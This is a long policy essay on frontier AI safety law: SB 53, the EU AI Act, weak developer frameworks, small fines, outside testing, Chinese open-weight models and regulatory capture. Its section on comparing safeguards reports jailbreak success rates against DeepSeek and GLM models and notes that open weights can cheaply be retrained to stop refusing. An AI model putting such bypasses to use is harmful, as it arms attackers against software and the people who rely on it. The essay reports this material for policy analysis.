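Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 safety frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from every framework would have scored 52%, so even the highest-scoring companies could have improved a lot by adopting practices from the others. Almost none of the companies gave a number for how much risk they would accept or specified the capabilities at which they would pause.

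Suppose one developer promises safeguards that cost $10 million a year, and a follower promises only to "consider appropriate measures", which costs it $1 million. If both publish their frameworks and do what they promised, both have complied with the law, and the follower still spends $9 million a year less. The law also makes the careful developer's position slightly worse, because it now risks a penalty if it falls short of its own higher standard, while the follower's promise is so vague that it would be hard to break.

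Outside audits are a limited check on developers. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines OpenAI's proposal for a federal law that builds on the state laws. Under that proposal, a developer would write its own framework, report on how it was following it, and decide what to redact from the report. The audit would not check whether the report was complete or the redactions were justified. Khan suggests that the law should specify what a report must contain, and that companies should file an unredacted copy with a regulator.

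Supporters of disclosure reasonably reply that a weak framework embarrasses the company once everyone can read it. Employees can refuse to work there, customers can ask for better terms, courts can hold the company to its commitments, and legislators can see what to fix. Brookings expects risk assessments to become normal in procurement and fundraising, so even startups the law exempts may adopt them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for better laws while the technology is changing too fast for detailed ones.

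Developers have faced some public pressure. The Midas Project used OpenAI's framework against it, and Bonta did the same with the company's public assurances. In September, lawmakers from California, New York and Illinois asked the leading companies to agree on a safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). But they were responding to the Hugging Face attack, which the reporting duty had missed. Embarrassment also works slowly on companies that are used to it. Meta's grade in the AI Safety Index rose by only 0.04 points in the second half of 2025, despite a public D.

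*Trust but Verify* also concedes that verification needs to improve. It argues that California must develop more capacity for outside evaluation and make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents.

### Fines compared with what a developer could gain

For a large developer, the expected fine in California rarely comes close to the gain from breaking the rules.

Suppose a developer has $10 billion in annual revenue and spends $2 billion a year on inference, and a new model will earn it $1 billion a year after running costs. If skipping a round of tests lets it release the model a week early, it gains about $19 million. Leaving out classifiers that it promised to run, and that would add 5% to its inference costs, saves it $100 million a year. The table shows how likely a maximum fine would have to be to outweigh each gain.

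| Rule | Maximum fine | Chance needed to outweigh $19 million | Chance needed to outweigh $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | Not possible | Not possible |
| New York or Illinois, one repeat violation | $3 million | Not possible | Not possible |
| EU AI Act | $300 million | 6% | 33% |

California would have to prove about 20 violations to cancel out one week's gain. It might do so if each day or each false statement counted as a separate violation, which no court has decided. Penalties for GPT-5.3-Codex would be small for OpenAI even if they ran into millions of dollars, which Nolan reported was possible depending on how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

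The maximum European fine is large enough to influence developers, but the AI Office prefers discussion to punishment. If developers think the chance of a maximum fine is 1%, its expected cost is $3 million, about a sixth of the gain from the early release.

OpenAI has similarly said that its new safeguards for training and testing needed substantial computing power and had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

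Bonta's suit offers a way around the low maximum penalty. A court can order a company to give up its profits from an unlawful practice, however large they are. Lawmakers could write the same remedy into a safety mandate, or set fines as a share of revenue, as the EU does.

### What compulsory outside testing would add

An outside tester can examine a model without relying on the developer's promises. If every covered model had to pass the same test before release, a follower could not save money by writing a weaker framework. According to CSIS, California's legislature amended SB 53 in July 2025 to include a milder requirement, that developers hire outside evaluators, but removed it before the final vote.

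A legal duty would also improve evaluators' access. When METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety groups, investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let them study only 18 days of activity, although it had noticed something irregular in May. Mission Local reported that the two groups also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Evaluators accept such terms because the company can otherwise refuse them access, and a law could give them the right to see what they need.

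Testing has limits that no law can remove. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an independent tester would have had less reason than OpenAI to find that the model lacked long-range autonomy, but it would have faced the same shortage of good tests. Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or an AI system's ability to improve itself, two of the dangers that worry lawmakers most.

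There is no certified profession of AI assessors yet either. The number of assessors needed depends on how many developers the law covers. The Future Society assumed that evaluating one model would take five people three months. If five leading developers each released four models a year, the 20 evaluations would require 25 full-time specialists. With 30 developers releasing models at the same rate, 150 would be needed.

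Finding 25 people is feasible, and Khan suggests that with only about five frontier labs, a government team might be faster and more independent than a new private industry. The UK's AI Security Institute already tests some frontier models, including an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. Finding 150 people would be much harder, because the companies want to hire them too. Of those who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third now works for California's Office of Emergency Services.

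A shortage of evaluators would matter most just before a release. Under OpenAI's federal proposal, a developer could release its model if the government's testers missed their deadline, and the testers could not block the release in any case. The agency's staffing would therefore limit how strong the test could be. Making developers wait for a result would be safer, but the delay would hurt a startup with one model and a few months of funding much more than a leader with several products already on sale.

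## Foreign and open-weight developers beyond the reach of the rules

A developer can stay outside a compulsory testing mandate by falling below its coverage threshold, by keeping its staff and assets where the mandate doesn't apply, or by releasing weights that other people run and modify. Some Chinese developers do all three, and their models are now good enough to take customers from the leading developers.

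### DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba under SB 53 and the AI Act

DeepSeek is a private company in Hangzhou. Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai outside China, makes the GLM models and is listed in Hong Kong. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen models.

Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter used for each token (a word or part of a word) it learns from. DeepSeek reported that its 2024 model V3 used 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of California's.

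Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. The model has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. If it used all of them for every token, it would have needed to train on 52 trillion tokens to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations in California's SB 53. Models of this kind usually use only a small share of their parameters for each token. If GLM-5.3 used a tenth, the same number of tokens would only bring it to Europe's threshold of 10^25. Later stages of training also count, so this calculation could understate the model's total compute. But GLM-5.3 probably falls outside SB 53 because it was trained with too little compute, not because Zhipu is Chinese.

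Zhipu would be exempt from most of SB 53's duties even if it trained a larger model, because its revenue is below the law's $500 million threshold. Its revenue was $105 million in 2025 and has doubled every year since 2022, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by CAISI, the US government centre that tests AI models. At that pace it would pass $500 million in 2028 and could become a large frontier developer under the law in 2029. Alibaba's group revenue is already far above the threshold, so a single training run above 10^26 operations would bring it under all of the law's duties.

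In Europe, GLM-5.3 would be an obvious candidate for the Commission's power to designate smaller models, because its danger comes from what it can do rather than from the computing power used to train it.

### Enforcing the rules against a company abroad

Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act exempts foreign companies. SB 53's definition of a frontier developer has no location requirement. The AI Act covers any provider that puts a model on the European market, even free of charge, and its preamble lists direct download as one way to do that.

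Collecting a fine is harder. California would first have to persuade a court that it had authority over the company, which usually means showing that the company had directed its business at the state. The state would then need assets to seize, because courts rarely enforce another country's penalties. Alibaba has shares trading in New York and data centres in the United States and Germany, while DeepSeek has much less to lose in either country.

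A regulator can influence a foreign company that wants access to its market, but only over the products it can keep out, as DeepSeek's privacy disputes in 2025 illustrate. When Italy's data protection authority questioned the company in January, DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the model's weights. South Korea had more success. DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app there in February and resumed them in April, after revising its privacy policy.

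### Europe's open-source exemption and where it ends

A developer qualifies for the AI Act's open-source exemption from Article 53's documentation duties only if it lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model, and publishes the model's weights, architecture and usage information. The Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude models whose licences require some commercial users to buy a separate licence. This could disqualify some Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, found that some Chinese developers' new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

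The exemption makes sense for ordinary models, because publishing a model already gives outsiders much of what the documentation would. It doesn't cover models with systemic risk, because outsiders can't tell from the weights how the developer tested for dangers or what it did about them. The Act's preamble adds that a developer may find it harder to comply after releasing a model openly. Zhipu would therefore have to meet every obligation in Article 55 for a model with systemic risk, most of them before release.

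After release, the duties can fall on a company other than the original developer. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, that is about 3.3 × 10^24, far more than anyone needs to remove its safeguards. If the original developer has clearly excluded the European market, a company that builds the model into a product for sale there counts as the provider, so regulators at least have a company within reach.

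California has no such rule. CSIS notes that SB 53 applies only to developers, whereas the vetoed SB 1047 would also have put duties on companies that supply computing power. A startup in San Francisco that downloads GLM-5.3 and sells access to it has not trained a frontier model, so SB 53 requires nothing of it.

### How far the open models trail

UK AISI, the British government's testing body, reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open models trailed the frontier on cyber by six to ten months through most of 2025, and by four to seven months in mid-2026. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI's overall measure put DeepSeek V4 Pro further behind, at about eight months. The table shows which closed models each open model roughly matched.

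| Open-weight model | Tester | Skill | Closed model it matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | US | Overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | US | Cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK | Attacks on simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |

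The two governments then tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test asked models to build working attacks from 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so for about 20 of the flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders, so a real one should be harder to break into.

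Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that Zhipu's open-weight model GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks on its own, the same ability that led Anthropic to keep Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, and the security firm Irregular found it the strongest open model it had tested. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, which still left it behind the leading models.

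How much a mandate on the leading developers can achieve alone depends on how far behind the other developers are. Suppose a leader sells a dangerous model with safeguards for two years, and an equally capable model without safeguards appears after six months. For the remaining 18 months, the leader's safeguards no longer keep that ability from attackers. The first six months are still useful to defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

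### How their safeguards compare

In 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models.

Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did better in CAISI's 2026 evaluation. It refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, even with a jailbreak, and none of the publicly known attacks that hide instructions in emails or documents hijacked it. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building an attack. It also answered more sensitive biological questions than the American models, though fewer than other Chinese ones. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks either. In Fasano and colleagues' tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but did not work on Claude.

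All of these tests overstate the safety of open models, because the testers used only prompts. Someone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing, which the House committees say costs a few thousand dollars in computing. The same is true of American open-weight models. Comparing Chinese open models with American closed ones therefore mixes differences in country with differences in openness, and the more important difference is probably that closed models stay on their developers' servers.

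### What Chinese law and Chinese developers require

Chinese developers have their own rules. Since August 2023, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have covered services offered to the public in mainland China. Before launching a service that could influence public opinion, a provider must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. A 2024 technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content.

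Registration before launch gives Chinese officials more power than California officials have. But the Chinese officials check mainly for banned political content, discrimination, and violations of privacy or intellectual property, and much less for content that helps with weapons or cyberattacks. The Interim Measures also exempt developers that do not offer a service to the public in China, so they do little to protect foreigners who download a model's weights.

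China's guidance goes further than its binding rules. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, covers loss of control and the use of AI to make biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. A government-backed laboratory in Shanghai helped write a detailed framework for frontier risks that year. In December 2024, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu joined an industry pledge to test their models for safety. Zhipu also promised at the Seoul summit to publish a safety framework, but none of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues found came from a Chinese developer.

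Zhipu delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability and used the time to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). SB 53 would not have required this precaution. Zhipu then released the weights under a licence with almost no restrictions. Two weeks is very little time for software companies to find and fix the flaws such a model could exploit.

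### When customers move to exempt suppliers

Leakage occurs when an activity moves to producers that a rule does not reach. If a mandate makes covered models more expensive or less useful, some customers may switch to models with weaker safeguards. If enough of them switch, the public could be less safe than it was before the mandate.

Suppose 1,000 businesses use covered models, and each business's use causes an expected $10 of harm to outsiders a year. A mandate cuts this to $4 per business, but a business that switches to an exempt supplier's model causes $16. If 200 businesses switch, total harm still falls from $10,000 to $6,400. Total harm rises only if more than 500 switch.

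The mandate backfires more easily if the leaders already had most of the safeguards. If it cuts harm only from $5 to $4 per business, it backfires once 84 of the 1,000 switch. But such a mandate would cost the leaders little, so it should drive few customers away.

The House committees obtained documents or briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and concluded that businesses across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warned that America's strategy of relying on frontier models could be losing ground to this cheaper alternative. The committees attributed the shift to low cost, easy customisation and nearly frontier-level performance, and did not cite safety mandates as a cause.

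Prices suggest that the leading developers would face nearly the same competition from foreign and open-weight models without a safety mandate. UK AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 to run on Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4 Pro. If classifiers make up 5% of Anthropic's cost of answering requests, and Anthropic charges at least enough to cover that cost, classifiers add at most about $4 to the $85. Removing them would close about a tenth of the price gap with GLM-5.2 and a twentieth of the gap with DeepSeek. These prices don't capture any customers lost when safeguards block legitimate requests.

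Attackers are a separate problem because they need only one unprotected model, even if few businesses use it. The House committees cite reports that the person who breached several South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. No rule on the leading developers would have prevented that, even if they had kept all their customers.

### The comparison with carbon

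Economists have studied leakage most closely in climate policy, where a carbon price in one region can push factories or sales to another. In a 2014 review of economic models, Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion found that on average about 14% of the emissions a region cut would reappear elsewhere. With a charge on imports, the average fell to about 6%.

The EU's charge, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, entered its main phase in January 2026. It covers imports such as steel, cement, aluminium and fertiliser. Suppose making a tonne of foreign steel releases two tonnes of carbon dioxide. The European carbon price is €75 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and the producer has already paid €20 per tonne at home. Once the EU has fully phased in the charge, the importer will owe 2 × (€75 − €20), or €110, for that tonne of steel. The foreign producer then gains nothing from its lower carbon price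 when it sells in Europe.

A similar levy on AI models would charge suppliers for the safeguards they leave out. In the price comparison above, the levy would be about $4, which would hardly affect anyone's choice of model. It would also be difficult to collect, because anyone can download a model's weights, whereas steel has to pass through customs. An inspector can also estimate a steelworks' emissions far more accurately than a model's chance of contributing to a disaster.

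Applying the same safety duties to every model sold in a market, wherever its developer is based, would be a closer equivalent. Article 55 of the EU AI Act already formally does this. It makes competition for European customers fairer if the Commission can enforce it, but it does not stop a criminal from using a private copy of a model.

### Using markets, cloud hosts and public contracts

By requesting a recall, the Commission could get an open-weight model removed from official download pages and commercial services, but this would not affect the copies people already had. UK AISI describes the loss of control after an open release as permanent. Europe has moved cautiously so far, and no ban on a Chinese model appears to have followed the AI Office's August requests for information.

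Cloud hosts are easier to regulate than foreign developers. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.3 takes up 320 gigabytes, more than two of Nvidia's H200 chips can hold in memory. Most businesses would rather pay a host than buy the hardware to run it. Lawmakers could require hosts to run classifiers on open models with dangerous abilities, which would give ordinary customers of those models the same protection as customers of a leading developer. An attacker could still rent an empty server and install a private copy, so hosts might also have to verify their customers' identities. None of the three enacted state laws on frontier AI requires hosts to do either.

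Lawmakers could also put duties on deployers, the businesses that use a model in their own products. Local courts can reach these businesses, but there are thousands of them, and many could not evaluate a frontier model. Europe's postponed duties for high-risk uses of AI will cover some deployers whichever model they choose, but not before December 2027.

Governments have made more use of their own purchasing power. Texas and New York barred DeepSeek from state government devices in early 2025, and that December Congress ordered the Pentagon to remove it from its systems. The House committees now want more information on which models American organisations are running. These measures target models by country of origin. A government that wanted to discourage free-riding would instead ask every supplier for evidence of working safeguards, which would also exclude American followers that lack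 them.

### Amodei and Huang on chips and open models

The United States has limited sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Zhipu is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to the company but does not stop Americans from using its models. Some of the controls have loosened. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

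Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends these licensed sales and warns that restrictions could help the Chinese chipmaker Huawei build a protected market. Amodei thinks the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Both could be right about the effects, since Chinese developers could have less computing power for several years while Huawei gained the customers and revenue to catch up later. Each man's company would also benefit from the policy he favours, because Nvidia would sell more chips and Anthropic's Chinese competitors would have fewer.

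For safety mandates, the most important question is whether chip controls lengthen the gap between the leaders and the exempt followers. If they stretched it from six months to twelve, defenders would have twice as long to prepare. But chip controls do nothing about models already released, and Chinese developers have ways to manage with less computing power. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, of copying American models' abilities on a large scale.

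Huang and Amodei also took opposite sides in the July dispute over open models, which followed Moonshot's release of Kimi K3. Liang (2026), in *Jensen Huang, Silicon Valley pushback against ban on Chinese open source AI*, reported that Huang argued American companies should remain free to use Chinese open models. He and other technology leaders warned that limits on open models could weaken cybersecurity, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models* (2026). Hsiao (2026), in *Jensen Huang backs open-weight AI*, described a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying for tighter controls. Amodei said he objected to selling chips to China, not to open models, according to *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026).

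### Reaching an agreement with China

China could close the gap in coverage by requiring its own developers to add safeguards. It has some reason to, since criminals can use open-weight models against Chinese banks as easily as Korean ones. Amodei wants the United States to try to coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. By extending the American lead, the controls could let American developers slow down without losing their position, but China may be reluctant to cooperate with a country that is trying to hold it back.

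By late 2026 the American and Chinese governments had agreed on very little. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline may help contain an accident, but it does not require Zhipu to test a model before releasing it. The House committees also mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did so for commercial or strategic reasons, leakage from future models would fall even without an agreement.

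### Whether mandates are aimed at open models

SB 53 gives little support to the charge that mandates are a way to get rid of open competitors. An open-weight developer can publish a framework and a transparency report as easily as a closed one, and the law does not require developers to keep control of their models. An open-weight developer will see fewer reportable incidents, because they happen on other people's computers, but it has to report only those it discovers.

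Article 55's duty to reduce systemic risks is harder for an open-weight developer to meet, because it has to rely on protections inside the model, such as removing dangerous material from the training data. UK AISI warns that users can often undo the training that makes a model refuse requests. If no built-in protection would work, the developer might have to keep the model closed. That would benefit closed competitors, but a regulator with no interest in helping them could reach the same decision, because nobody can recall released weights if the model proves dangerous.

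Openness also has advantages. UK AISI points out that users can run an open model privately, adapt it and rely on it not to change, and that some safety research requires access to the weights. Blocking an open model may achieve little if a similar one is already available. Now that anyone can download GLM-5.3, holding back an equally capable American model would deny attackers almost no capability and leave customers who want an open model with a Chinese one. The House committees found that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight alternative, and their first group of recommendations is about building one.

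This argument covers only models no more dangerous than the best open one. Lawmakers could therefore restrict open release only for models that are clearly more dangerous, which would spare most open developers. But the limit would rise whenever a developer outside their jurisdiction released a stronger open model, so companies such as Zhipu or DeepSeek would in effect set the level of danger that American and European law allowed.

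## How to tell capture from regulation in the public interest

A regulator that kept a dangerous open-weight model off the market would help closed developers even if none of them had asked it to. A company's gain from a rule is therefore weak evidence that the company captured the regulator. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, proposed a stricter test.

### What an accuser has to show

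Carpenter and Moss define capture as a process in which an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges it must do three things:

1. give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could prove wrong
2. show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's
3. show that the industry acted with intent, and plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move

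Critics who allege capture need an account of the public interest, which means saying what a better policy would look like. They also need evidence that companies intended to shape the rule and acted to do so. Showing that some companies benefit is not enough, because almost every rule helps some companies more than others.

Some famous accusations of capture fail this test. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created a federal railway commission. He expected the commission to come to share the railways' view and shield them from harsher laws. His letter records only a prediction by one man with a stake in the outcome, though scholars have often cited it as proof of capture.

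In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasting, and economists later blamed established stations that wanted to keep out competitors. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, report that listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the decision, and that there is no evidence that the stations exerted improper influence.

The uneven effects of workplace and pollution rules did not justify Bartel and Thomas's conclusion that regulation had become a predatory device, because effects alone don't establish a motive. Carpenter (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, notes that policy can match an industry's wishes for reasons other than capture, for example because the industry and the public want the same thing.

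Wallach, in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, calls the definition "exceptionally demanding" because people disagree about what the public interest is. He notes that Carpenter and Moss cannot name a case that indisputably meets it. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest, but even there they find the airlines' role hard to prove. Hardly any accusation of capture will meet the definition if the best-known example in American history doesn't clearly do so.

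Carpenter and Moss accept that their test will miss some real capture, because they think false accusations are more common. Their test is reasonable for judging what has already happened but would be a poor standard for deciding on precautions, since a legislature can require independent evaluators without first proving that a company corrupted the existing ones.

### Strong and weak capture

Capture is strong if the public would be better off with no rule, or with a completely new one. It is weak if the rule still does more good than harm but less good than it could. In a simplified version of Moss and Carpenter's calculation, a rule's net benefit is *B* − *K* − *C*, where *B* is its benefit, *K* its cost and *C* what the public loses through capture. Capture is strong when *C* is greater than *B* − *K*.

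The table uses invented figures, in millions of dollars a year.

| Rule | *B* | *K* | *C* | Net benefit | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure law | 20 | 5 | 10 | 5 | Weak |
| Power to block releases, some industry influence | 200 | 50 | 30 | 120 | Weak |
| Power to block releases, heavy industry influence | 200 | 50 | 180 | −30 | Strong |

Capture halves the benefit of the disclosure law, but repealing the law would still cost the public $5 million a year. Removing the industry's influence would gain the public $10 million. The blocking power with some industry influence loses three times as much to capture as the disclosure law does, but it is still a much better rule. Repeal makes sense only in the last row, and even there the public would gain more from repairing the rule.

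Repeal is a particularly bad answer when the industry has used its influence to weaken a rule. Carpenter and Moss call this "corrosive capture," and they think it is now probably much more common than the use of rules to keep out competitors. Abolishing a rule that companies have already weakened would give them the rest of what they wanted. If the rule can't be fixed, the government can replace it, as the US Interior Department replaced its offshore drilling regulator after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

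### Why motive and effect need separate answers

In the 2000s the cigarette maker Philip Morris lobbied for the Food and Drug Administration to regulate tobacco. Wallach finds it easy to believe that the company mainly wanted to hold back upstart competitors. But the law that Congress passed in 2009 could have improved public health whatever Philip Morris wanted. Conversely, an executive who truly fears AI can propose a rule that does more harm than good. So Karpf can be right both that Amodei is sincere and that someone else should write the rules.

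Only a law's effects matter when a legislator is deciding whether to keep it. A harmful rule deserves repeal even if everyone who wrote it meant well, so its critics don't need to prove capture. A company's motive matters more when lawmakers decide how far to trust its evidence or whether to let it draft the next bill. Wallach worries that talk of capture lets people skip the argument about effects, because they can dismiss anyone who defends the policy as a tool of the industry.

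### Testing SB 53

Critics make opposite accusations against California's disclosure law, and the evidence for them differs.

Leading developers have been accused of using SB 53 to burden smaller rivals. To serve the public interest, a safety law should prevent more harm than it causes through compliance costs and lost competition, but it is hard to show that SB 53 moved policy away from that goal. The law spares small developers most of its duties, and the estimated costs for larger ones are a small share of revenue. Nobody has shown that the law drove out a competitor or stopped one from starting. Without that harm, the leading developers' motives don't make SB 53 a case of capture.

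The accusation that companies weakened the law is stronger. A critic could argue that the public interest requires developers to reduce catastrophic risks regardless of what they have promised. California and New York both enacted lighter laws than their legislatures first passed. These changes suited the industry, but they went against the public interest only if the stricter versions would have worked, which Newsom and the trade groups doubted. A shift away from the public interest is therefore plausible but unproven.

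The lobbying record shows that the industry acted extensively. Lehane's account of OpenAI's influence on the California and New York laws is better evidence than Olney's letter because he was describing work his company had done, though a lobbyist has reason to exaggerate his influence. Newsom's working group also recommended disclosure, so the industry was not the only cause. But the test requires only that the industry plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change, and it probably did.

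Intent is harder to establish. Carpenter and Moss count a policy as capture only if an industry knowingly pushed it away from the public interest. OpenAI clearly wanted lighter and more uniform duties, but it may have believed that these were best for everyone. Carpenter and Moss also suggest that deregulation by elected lawmakers is less likely to count as capture than deregulation by an agency, because voters can approve it or punish the lawmakers for it.

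Even if new evidence filled these gaps, SB 53 would be an example of weak capture. It costs developers little, and it made OpenAI answer in public for its own safety framework. The remedy would be to add the missing protections.

### Testing a government power to block releases

Congress has not created the regime that Amodei proposes, so nobody can have captured it yet. One standard for the public interest is that the government should block a model when the expected harm exceeds the benefits, but there are no decisions yet to compare with that standard. Khan says that much of what OpenAI's rival proposal would need, including thresholds and institutions to assess models, does not exist yet either.

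Anthropic has publicly pushed for uniform safety mandates, and Sacks says the company wrote a draft bill. This proves that Anthropic wants the mandates, but not that it intends to skew regulators' decisions in its own favour.

*Regulatory Capture Recaptured*, a review of the book, highlights Carpenter's distinction between capture of a statute and capture of the agency that applies it. A blocking regime would be more exposed to agency capture than a disclosure law, because officials would have to judge individual models. Suppose the agency cleared leaders' models in 30 days on average and followers' models in 90. The gap could be a sign of capture, or leaders might submit better evidence. Moss and Carpenter cite research showing that large firms can gain such advantages without capture. A fair test would compare models with similar test results and equally complete applications. If the gap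 remained, investigators could look for contacts between companies and officials that might explain it.

The blocking power could do more good than disclosure, but also more damage if the regulator is captured. In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic asks for authority "with teeth" but warns against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power". Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei thinks even more aggressive regulation might be necessary later. Lawmakers should therefore expect the power to grow and build in protection against capture from the start.

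### Thresholds that move with the frontier

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy analyst Dean Ball shares Sacks's worry that a fixed threshold will eventually cover smaller firms. A threshold that rises with the frontier would avoid this, but it would stop covering followers whose models are no less dangerous than before. If the law tied the threshold to the largest training run, a leader could raise it above a follower's model by training a larger model.

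Ball would rather regulate companies than models. He notes that many compute thresholds would have missed early reasoning models, which gained much of their ability in a later stage of training. A company-wide rule could cover every model a company builds, including those it uses only internally. But lawmakers would still have to define a frontier company, and the lobbying would then be over that definition. Lawmakers could also let an agency raise or lower the threshold, provided it published the test results behind each change. That would make it harder to hide a change that served only the leading companies.

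### Evaluators that developers neither choose nor pay

Under Illinois's law, developers choose and pay their auditors, so a strict auditor may lose next year's contract. A government could instead collect a fee from developers and assign the auditors itself.

An experiment on industrial pollution in Gujarat, India, which the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013, supports this approach. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported illegal pollution as legal. In the experiment, auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others would recheck some of their readings. They became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution. Auditors paid by AI developers have the same incentive to please their clients, though rechecking their work would be harder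 because a model's dangers are much harder to measure than smoke.

### Published reasons and appeals

Moss and Carpenter credit public comment periods and court review with limiting capture. An agency that had to publish its reasons for blocking one model and clearing another would find it harder to favour a company without anyone noticing. It could leave details that would help an attacker out of the published reasons and show them to a court in private.

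Appeals can also push an agency towards leniency. A developer whose model the agency blocks has a strong reason to sue, but hardly anyone has as strong a reason to challenge an approval, and the people an approved model endangers may lack standing, the legal right to bring a case. Officials who expect only developers to sue will find it safer to approve. Wallach describes a proposal by the law professor Elizabeth Magill to give more people standing and let courts review an agency's failure to act.

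The speed of appeals also matters. A leading developer can wait a year for a court to overturn a mistaken decision, but a startup with six months of funding can't. A short deadline for deciding appeals would therefore help the startup more.

### Expiry dates

An expiry date makes a law lapse unless the legislature renews it. This is useful against rules that protect established companies, because supporters of the rules have to justify them again. It works badly when the industry wants less regulation, because companies then only need to block the renewal, which would be easy in a deadlocked Congress.

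Lawmakers could put an expiry date on exemptions instead of duties. If SB 53's $500 million exemption lapsed after three years unless the legislature renewed it, the companies that benefit would have to show that their models were still harmless enough to exempt. Small startups might find that hard, so the legislature would need an independent study before the deadline.

Regular review is a milder alternative, because the law stays in force while officials examine it. Moss and Carpenter report an argument that these reviews make capture more expensive, because a company has to win again at each review.

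### Public funding for expertise

Public funding would let an agency test models itself instead of relying on the developers. Moss and Carpenter describe research that links the independence of three American public health agencies partly to their own scientific expertise. They also suggest appointing internal "devil's advocates" to argue against the prevailing view. Such appointments could help counter what the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture, in which officials come to see the world as the industry does. AI evaluators are at particular risk because they often share the developers' training, friends and career prospects.

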